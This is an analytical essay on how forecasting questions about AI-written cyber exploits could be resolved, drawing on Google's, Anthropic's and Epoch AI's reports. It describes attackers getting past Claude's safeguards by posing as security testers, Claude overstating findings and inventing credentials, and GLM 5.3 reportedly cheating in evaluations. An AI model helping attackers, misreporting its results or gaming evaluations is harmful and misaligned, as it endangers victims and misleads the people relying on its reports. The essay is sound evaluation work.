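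| Data stolen from victims | The attacks succeeded, mainly against French media, entertainment and education websites | The same server held password-guessing scripts, which could also have let the attackers in |
| Comments in Russian | The operator speaks Russian | Anyone can write or generate Russian comments |

The link between the framework and the victims matters most for a question about exploits. None of Markovic, Riley or Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, connects a particular victim to an exploit that the framework wrote. A comment in the settings called the project a "pilot", so the operator may have only just started using it. Someone who built such a system and connected it to several models probably broke into something with it, but that is an argument from plausibility.

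Another comment was an instruction to enter the access keys for the models "right here, not in the chat". That sounds like a coding assistant talking to its user, although a person could have written it for a colleague. If an AI wrote the comment, the use of Russian is evidence only of the language someone used with the assistant, and the framework itself may be partly AI-written.

Otto describes an attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". Google's sentence covers only finding and exploiting flaws, so it would still be true if a person had then searched the victims' files by hand. A resolver could accept Google's narrower claim for a question about autonomous exploits, but would need a claim as broad as Otto's for a question about autonomous attacks.

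### A spying campaign in Claude's logs

Anthropic could see much more of the AI's work in the campaign it disclosed in November 2025, because the attackers used its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

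People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Claude did most of the work in between. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw in a web system, writing an exploit, confirming that it worked, and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

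Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic described the figure as a share of "the campaign", which is broader because it includes strategy. Neither document gives the unit of measurement, which greatly affects the result. Measured by time, the human share in the web example was between 1% and 14%. Measured by number of actions, it was probably smaller, since people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign while Claude made thousands of requests at its peak. But measured by importance, a person who picks the victim and approves the attack has arguably contributed much more than 20%.

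Anthropic acknowledges that it only has "visibility into Claude usage", so the estimate would also leave out any time the attackers spent studying a victim by hand and any work they did with another company's model. Anthropic argues that the speed of the requests proves the model was working autonomously. That speed rules out a person typing each request, but a script written by a person can also send requests quickly. The attackers had built such software around Claude to break the attack into tasks and manage its stages.

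PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* describes scepticism about the 80-90% figure, citing the technology site Ars Technica and the security specialist Dan Tentler. Critics also objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account. The full report contains no file hashes, network addresses, prompts or logs, and it doesn't name the victims or the vulnerable software.

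This criticism is fair, but the missing items would have been evidence for different claims. Hashes and network addresses help defenders recognise the same attackers elsewhere, so they would have helped confirm that the campaign took place. They would have revealed very little about what the AI did, particularly because the attackers mostly used open-source tools that many other people also use. Prompts and logs would have been the evidence for the 80 to 90% figure. Publishing them might have taught other attackers how to get past Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic could have shown them to an outside expert in confidence.

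The day after publication, Anthropic corrected one number in the shorter post, changing the speed of the attack from thousands of requests per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a difference of perhaps a thousandfold. The error doesn't undermine the rest of the account, but outsiders had no data they could have used to catch it.

Claude's reports to the attackers often overstated its findings and sometimes included invented ones, such as passwords that didn't work. Even an unaltered log may therefore record successes that never happened. Anthropic's staff also used Claude "extensively" to analyse the investigation's data. This is sensible for an enormous log, but a resolver would want to know how they checked Claude's conclusions.

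### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, mainly by how well they show that an AI wrote an exploit.

| Evidence | How it could be forged or mistaken | Did an AI write it? | Does it work? | Did the AI work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code style | A person adds or deletes comments, or an AI tidies a person's code | Weak | No evidence | No evidence |
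| Recovered tools | Attackers leave a decoy, or never used the tool | Moderate | Strong, if a verifier can run the exploit | Shows the design only |
| AI provider's logs | Attackers paste in work from elsewhere, or the AI reports false successes | Strong for that provider's models | Weak without evidence from the victim | Good, but blind to outside work |
| Seized machines | The owner wipes or plants files, or used a second computer | Strong | Strong, if the exploit is there | Usually the best available |
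| Court findings | The court accepts an agreed story, or never considers the AI | Strong, if the court examined it | Strong, if the court examined it | Strong, if the court examined it |

Code style will probably become less useful as evidence of AI authorship. Attackers who read Google's May report know which comments to delete, and anyone who wants attention can add them. An AI-like style may even be slight evidence that an exploit doesn't work. Otto reports that after the maintainers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and an AI had probably written them.

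In the opposite case, an exploit clearly works but there is little evidence that an AI wrote it. Riley describes a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, starting four days after the flaws became public. Investigators believe the attackers used language models to build the exploits. This is reasonable, because security researchers had used such models to write working exploits for the same flaws within a day. But speed alone wouldn't prove it, since a skilled person might also write an exploit in four days, and an attacker could copy one that somebody else had published.

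Recovered tools are stronger evidence when they contain instructions for a model. Google's May report describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app that sends a built-in prompt to a named version of Gemini. This leaves little doubt that the app uses AI when it runs, but it doesn't show that an AI wrote the app. A resolver could easily overlook this distinction.

Traces in a victim's network have a similar limitation. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked intrusions by autonomous agents that used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Such traces can be good evidence that an AI carried out an attack, but the AI may have used an exploit that a person wrote.

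A provider's logs are the closest thing to a transcript, and the provider can check them for any hints the attacker gave the model that would rule out a claim of autonomous development. But an attacker can paste a finished exploit into a chat and ask the model to improve it, and the log won't show who wrote the original. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no provider's log. Because exploit_agent used several models, each provider could have seen only part of the work.

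An AI company's admission that criminals misused its product is more believable because it is embarrassing. But the same report can also advertise how capable the model is, and Anthropic uses its report to recommend that defenders use AI too. Google has similar interests because it sells both AI models and security services. These motives are a reason to want outside confirmation, particularly of the more striking numbers, but they aren't evidence that either company invented anything.

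A seized computer could contain drafts of the exploit, chat histories from several AI providers and records from local models, all with dates. Investigators could compare these with the providers' logs, which the computer's owner can't edit, so a match would be hard to fake. The main gap would be anything the attacker did on another device or discussed in person.

Court findings come last in the table because a judge or jury may hear both sides question the evidence. Their value depends on what the court had to decide. A court can convict a hacker without considering the AI's role, because breaking into a computer is usually a crime whoever wrote the exploit. If the hacker pleads guilty, the court may accept a statement that nobody has challenged. A defendant might exaggerate the AI's part to look less responsible. And a trial can easily end years after a forecasting question closes.

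### What the three reports could settle

The evidence for the May exploit is mostly code style. For exploit_agent it is recovered tools, and for the spying campaign it is a provider's logs and confirmed intrusions. None of the accounts of these three cases includes a seized machine or a court finding.

| | May zero-day | exploit_agent | Spying campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exploit works | Uncertain | Probable | Probable |
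| An AI wrote it | Probable for the script, uncertain for the discovery | Probable | Very probable |
| Nobody supplied the decisive part | Almost no evidence | Plausible from the design | Uncertain |

If the question accepts Google's judgment, the May case could justify a Yes on whether criminals had used AI to help develop a zero-day exploit. It wouldn't be enough to show that an AI had developed one alone, because "support" covers anything from finding the flaw to writing the help menu.

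The spying campaign is rated only "probable" for a working exploit because Anthropic doesn't explain how the attackers got into each victim's systems. Anthropic writes that the campaign relied very little on advanced exploit development, so stolen passwords and standard tools may account for much of its success. Whether human help disqualifies the campaign depends on the wording of the question. A person who approves an attack adds no information about the flaw, so under the rules for autonomous development, approval wouldn't disqualify an exploit that Claude had already written and tested. It would disqualify the campaign from a question about attacks with no human in the loop. The table lists human help as "uncertain" because the unpublished prompts could also contain hints.

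If a question asks only whether any AI has written an exploit that worked in a real attack, one qualifying case is enough. Suppose a resolver thinks the May zero-day has a 30% chance of qualifying, exploit_agent 70% and the spying campaign 70%. If the three judgments were independent, the chance that at least one qualifies would be 94%. The true chance would be somewhat lower, because two of the cases come from the same team at Google, and a mistake in its methods could affect both.

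If a question rules out human involvement, exploit_agent is the main evidence that the attack qualifies. Google's analysts could make that case much stronger with a log of one complete attack, from the patch's release to the break-in, and confirmation from the victim.

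## What would a sound question say, and how would a recent claim fare under it?

Google's analysts would have more reason to share such a log if they knew beforehand that it could resolve a question. The proposed question below, about Firefox, specifies what claimants will need. It covers the second half of 2026, so it can be tested on a real claim from October.

### A model question

**Will an independent verifier confirm that an AI system, without disqualifying human help, developed an exploit in the second half of 2026 that lets a web page steal a file from a Firefox user?**

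> **Event.** Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, an AI system finishes an exploit that meets every condition below. Within the same period, the claimant publishes a hash of the exploit and its transcript, or gives the exploit and transcript to an accepted verifier.

The hash or the deposit fixes a date that nobody can change later.

> **Target.** The exploit works on the release build of Mozilla's newest stable version of desktop Firefox as of the date of the hash or deposit. Firefox runs with its default settings on a fully patched Windows 11 computer. Any flaw in Firefox or Windows counts, whether or not it was already public.

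This stops a claimant from picking an old version, and nobody has to argue about which flaw the exploit used.

> **Success check.** A user opens one web page and does nothing else. Within ten minutes, a server outside the computer receives the contents of a file from the user's documents folder. The tester puts a new random value in the file before each run and reads the exploit's code to check for shortcuts.

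A crash can't pass this check, and neither can an exploit that controls only the process displaying the page.

> **Runs.** The exploit succeeds in at least five of its first ten complete runs, each on a fresh copy of the target.

An attacker with many visitors can tolerate some failures, but an exploit that works 20% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing.

> **Human help.** Before the AI starts, people may choose Firefox as the target, build general tools, give the AI access to public information and write general instructions. Nobody may point it to a particular flaw, fix or part of Firefox, or advise it on the exploit. The verifier tests the AI's own final version, changing only file paths and network addresses. The claimant hands over records of every session on Firefox, including preliminary tests.

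The AI may read public fixes because attackers can read them too, but it has to work out for itself which ones are useful.

> **Verifiers.** A verifier must be Mozilla, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute, or a security firm that the forecasting platform chooses. It must not have made the AI system, helped to develop the exploit, or bet on the question.

With four choices, the question can survive a refusal from any one of them.

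> **Evidence.** By 31 March 2027, a verifier publishes a statement that the exploit met these conditions. The statement gives the version tested, the number of successful runs, the hash, any changes to the exploit and who paid for the test. If a verifier announces by that date that it has begun a test, the deadline moves once, to 31 May 2027. Nobody has to publish the exploit.

The extra months give Mozilla time to fix the flaws before anyone discusses them.

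> **Missing or disputed evidence.** If no verifier has published such a statement by the deadline, the question resolves as No. If people disagree about whether a statement meets the conditions, a three-member panel, named when the question opens, decides by majority within 14 days. The question resolves as ambiguous only if verifiers contradict each other and the panel can't tell which is right.

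Forecasters then know in advance how the question will resolve if nothing is reported. Without such a rule, a question may end without an answer, which is fairly common. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical share of Metaculus questions that were annulled at about 8%.

Mentioning the verifier makes the headline clumsy, but a shorter one, such as "Will an AI hack Firefox?", would mislead forecasters because the answer also depends on whether somebody confirms the hack.

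### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

The October claim comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. It concerns GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks the model first among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Ament and colleagues tested whether it could attack Firefox during the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers.

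Mozilla puts its fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the version that contains them. It describes them as ordinary improvements, so an attacker has to work out which changes repair a security flaw. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the set-up, drawing on Epoch's full report. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 the Firefox version to attack, a few simple tools and everything public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached the stable release, then gave it no more help. The model recognised the security fixes and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

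The web page had to steal the file as soon as someone opened the page, with no further clicks. GLM 5.3 did this on all six releases from Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1, and its fastest attempt took about 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

The study's title describes turning public fixes into exploits, which is only part of what the model did. On the most recent versions, Firefox's other defences still protected the file, so the model needed an unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. According to Cornelißen, it found this flaw by itself in every attempt. Those exploits were therefore partly N-day and partly zero-day, and a question that accepted only exploits built from public fixes would have to exclude them.

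The six successes also aren't independent evidence, because they all relied on the same flaw. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but it isn't known whether GLM 5.3 could exploit 159.0.

The cost of roughly $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Dividing Epoch's whole Firefox budget by six gives more than $16,000. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) mention only the lower figure in their one-paragraph summary in *The Epoch Brief*. The model question sets no cost limit, so the difference wouldn't affect the answer, but it would matter to a question about what a hacker with little money can do.

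The main limit on the result is the failure to exploit Chrome. Ament and colleagues warn that this failure isn't strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. A question on whether AI can exploit "a major browser" would have resolved yes on the Firefox result alone.

### The study, clause by clause

The table is based on Epoch's summary of its report and on the press accounts. If a point is unclear, a resolver would check the full report or ask Epoch.

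| Clause | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unclear | The dates fit, but the summary mentions no hash or deposit |
| Target | Partly met | Exact versions with defences on, but no operating system named |
| Success check | Probably met | The right result, though perhaps without a new random value each time |
| Runs | Unclear | No count of runs for any finished exploit |
| Human help | Probably met | One general instruction, but the preliminary tests need checking |
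| Verifiers | Not met on this evidence | Epoch developed the exploits itself |
| Evidence | Still open | A verifier has until 31 March 2027 |
| Missing or disputed evidence | Heading for No | The default applies unless a verifier reports |

The exploit could fail the target clause because of when the attack took place. Epoch limited the model to information that was public when each version came out, which imitates an attack on an up-to-date browser. But if the researchers attacked Firefox 156.0 in October, users already had a newer version. Firefox now releases a new version every week, so a claimant whose AI starts on release day and takes the full 48 hours has about five days left to publish a hash. That is enough time for someone who already knows the rule, but a claimant who hears of it a month later will be too late.

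Epoch may have met the condition without intending to. It told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw in time for the October fix, and Mozilla is an accepted verifier. If Epoch also gave Mozilla a finished exploit and its transcript while Firefox 158.0.1 was the newest version, that would count as a deposit.

According to the summary's subtitle, GLM 5.3 "reliably" exploited the patch gap. This seems to mean that the model succeeded against all six versions, which is closer to a development success rate than to exploit reliability, because each of the six web pages could still fail for most of its visitors.

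The evidence on human help is better. The opening instruction told the model to read recent fixes but didn't name a flaw. The model was released before any of the six versions, so it can't have memorised a published exploit for them. The preliminary tests are the weakest part of this evidence. If the researchers learned from them which fixes were promising and then adjusted the tools to suit, some of the answer could have leaked into the set-up. The summary contains no sign of this. But a model might keep finding the same flaw either because it is good at finding it or because the set-up steered it there, which is why the clause calls for the records of every session.

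A verifier would also have to read the code and transcripts closely. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular tested the same model and found that it broke its instructions in some evaluations. The model's successes in multistage attacks came from separate evaluations, so this finding isn't evidence that it cheated in those, let alone in Epoch's experiment.

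Epoch didn't make GLM 5.3 and has less reason than Z.ai to exaggerate what it can do, but nobody should be the only judge of an exploit they helped to produce. Other evidence supports Epoch's. Mozilla's fix shows that the unpublished flaw was real. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some of its fixes, although the article doesn't mention Epoch's experiment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits autonomously. This evidence makes it very likely that Epoch's exploits worked, but none of it comes from someone else running them, so the model question would still resolve No if nothing more came out.

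### What strictness costs

A No in that case would mislead anyone who took it as a statement about what AI can do. Strict rules prevent false claims from counting, but they also make the question partly about what people disclose. The chance that a question resolves Yes is:

**P(Yes) = P(event) × P(confirmed if it happened) + P(no event) × P(falsely confirmed if it didn't)**

Suppose there is a 90% chance that an AI will develop the exploit. If it does, there is a 40% chance that a verifier will confirm it in time. If it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that a verifier will wrongly confirm a claim anyway. Then:

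0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.36 + 0.005 = **0.365**

A forecaster who is almost sure that the exploit will exist should therefore put Yes at only 36.5%. Becoming certain of the event would raise that forecast by 3.5 percentage points, while learning that the chance of confirmation is 50% rather than 40% would raise it by 9 points. With these numbers, forecasters gain more from studying the habits of companies and verifiers than from studying the abilities of AI.

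A looser rule might accept any detailed announcement. Suppose it would confirm 95% of real exploits, but if there were no real exploit, a false or exaggerated claim would pass 30% of the time. The next table compares the two rules when the event is likely and when it is unlikely.

| Rule | Chance of the event | Chance of Yes | Chance it happened, after a Yes | Chance it happened, after a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
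| Strict | 90% | 36.5% | 99% | 85% |
| Loose | 90% | 88.5% | 97% | 39% |
| Strict | 10% | 8.5% | 47% | 7% |
| Loose | 10% | 36.5% | 26% | 1% |

A forecast of 36.5% is possible whether the exploit almost certainly exists or almost certainly doesn't, and someone who quotes the number without reading the criteria can't tell which.

When the event is likely, the strict rule helps very little. A Yes is already trustworthy under the loose rule, and after a No under the strict rule, there is still an 85% chance that the exploit exists. The strict rule is more useful for surprising events. If the event is only 10% likely, a Yes is wrong about three times in four under the loose rule and about half the time under the strict one. A question about Firefox in late 2026 can probably use looser rules than one about an exploit that spreads between locked phones without any action by their owners.

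### Ways to reduce the cost

Question writers have several ways to keep a strict standard of proof without losing so much information. The table shows how Epoch's study would fare under each if no verifier came forward.

| Remedy | Result for Epoch's study | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | Claimed: Yes. Confirmed: No | Forecasters have to answer twice |
| Graded outcomes | "Detailed claim, not confirmed" | More boundaries to dispute |
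| Named panel with discretion | Probably Yes | Forecasters must predict the panel |
| Commissioned test | Depends on the test | Expense |

The easiest remedy is to pair two questions: whether a credible group will claim such an exploit, and whether a verifier will confirm it. If forecasters put the first at 80% and the second at 36%, they expect a 45% chance of confirmation if a claim is made. The gap shows readers that the low figure isn't a judgement about AI alone, though it doesn't show whether forecasters expect false claims or true ones that nobody checks.

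Graded outcomes put the same information into one question. The answers might be no claim, a detailed claim, a confirmed exploit with human help, and a confirmed exploit without it. The writer has to define every boundary, including how detailed a "detailed claim" must be. Epoch's study would probably count as a detailed claim under any reasonable definition, but people could dispute whether an announcement like Anyday's does, because it didn't separate crashes from exploits.

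A panel with broader powers could weigh all the evidence about GLM 5.3 and answer Yes without a formal reproduction. Under the model question, the panel can interpret a verifier's statement but can't replace one. Giving it more discretion would lead to fewer misleading Nos, but the result would then depend on who sits on the panel.

Agreement between similar judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve 1,499 forecasting questions, two with identical instructions and one with different ones. The first two disagreed with each other on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third on 100 or more. People who think alike probably also disagree less, so a sensible panel would include someone who writes exploits, someone who knows the target and someone experienced in resolving questions. They should record their votes before discussing the case.

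The platform could raise the chance of confirmation by paying a firm to test any serious claim. If that chance rose from 40% to 80%, the forecast in the example would rise from 36.5% to 72.5%. The firm can't test an exploit that the claimant won't hand over, so the platform should ask the claimant to agree to share it before paying the firm.

The platform could also commission a test of the AI itself, which would remove the need for a claimant. Anyone can run an open-weight model like GLM 5.3, but testing a closed model requires its maker's cooperation. The set-up could be expensive, as Epoch's was. A failure would show only that one system failed in one set-up, as Epoch's attempts on Chrome did, and wouldn't establish that no AI could have written the exploit. The question's headline should therefore name the test, for example "Will GLM 5.3 pass this test on 1 December?"

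### The case for trusting a named source

All these arrangements take more work than many questions are worth. A much simpler rule would be: "This resolves Yes if Epoch AI reports by 31 December 2026 that an AI system autonomously built a web page that steals files from users of an up-to-date version of Firefox." The October study would have settled it on the day of publication, without a verifier, a panel or a copy of the exploit.

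Under this rule, forecasters also know that they are predicting a report by Epoch, and they can study what Epoch tends to test and publish. A source with a reputation to protect has reason to be careful. When the event is already likely, the table above suggests that a stricter rule would make a Yes only slightly more reliable. For real attacks, a named source may be the only workable option.

The choice of source matters. OpenAI credits its GPT-6 Cyber model with the 948 Linux exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). If a question had accepted OpenAI as its source, all 948 would have counted at once, and OpenAI would have been judging its own claim. Epoch is a better source for GLM 5.3 because it didn't build the model.

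The criteria must also fit the words that the source is likely to use. Laurente-Ticong describes the framework that Google found on an attacker's server as "designed to analyze security patches and generate exploits". That description is enough for a Yes if the question asks whether Google has reported an AI tool for writing exploits. If the question asks whether Google has reported a tool that actually wrote one, the resolver needs a different statement from Google.

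A source may also never publish what the question needs. In a random sample of 100 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, an expert found three that should have been annulled, all because data was unavailable. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. For the other two, the accepted sources didn't publish the required figures, which the question writer could have caught by checking what those sources had published before.

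Sources also change their methods. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under a single CVE number, but now publishes a separate advisory for each. A question that counted Firefox's CVE numbers could change from No to Yes even if the browser's security stayed the same. The criteria can guard against this by defining what to count as well as naming who counts it.

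For most questions about likely events, a named source independent of the AI's maker is probably the better choice. The full model question is more suitable when the claim would be surprising, a lot of money depends on the answer, or policymakers may act on it.

### Late evidence and withdrawn claims

The evidence deadline should depend on how quickly users receive fixes. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla keeps reports on fixed security flaws private until most users have updated, so some evidence will always arrive after the patch. Three months should be enough for a browser that updates every week. Epoch's researchers worry more about phones and routers. Cornelißen notes that updates for these devices often take weeks or months, so a question about a router might need six months or longer.

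If a confirmation arrives after the deadline, the answer should stay No. Forecasters knew the deadline and allowed for it, and a question that can reopen at any time is never settled. The platform can add a note with the later finding, so that people who use the record to study AI don't mistake a late confirmation for a failed exploit. The single extension in the model question covers the most frustrating case, when a verifier is halfway through its tests at the deadline.

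How a withdrawn claim should be treated depends on why it was withdrawn. If a company withdraws its announcement on a lawyer's advice after a verifier has seen the exploit succeed in eight out of ten runs, the exploit still works and the verifier's statement should stand. If the company withdraws because it learns that an engineer named the flaw in a preliminary session, the exploit still works but fails the clause on human help. If the verifier withdraws its own statement before the deadline, the claim is no longer confirmed, and the default answer applies unless another verifier confirms the claim.

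Withdrawals are harder to handle after the question has resolved. Reversing an answer is unfair to people who relied on it, but keeping a false one is unfair to those who forecast correctly. A reasonable compromise is to allow a correction for 60 days, and only if the verifier retracts its statement or the panel finds that someone faked the evidence. New doubts about whether five successes in ten were luck shouldn't be enough.

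These rules don't require anyone to publish a dangerous exploit, but even a verifier's short statement can do harm if it comes too early. Attackers who read "An AI-written exploit works on the current Firefox" learn that there is a flaw to find. The verifier should wait to publish the statement until Mozilla has shipped a fix. If the fix is late, the verifier can give the statement to the panel in confidence before the deadline, provided the criteria accept this in place of publication. The panel could then announce only the answer, and the verifier could publish the rest once users are safe.
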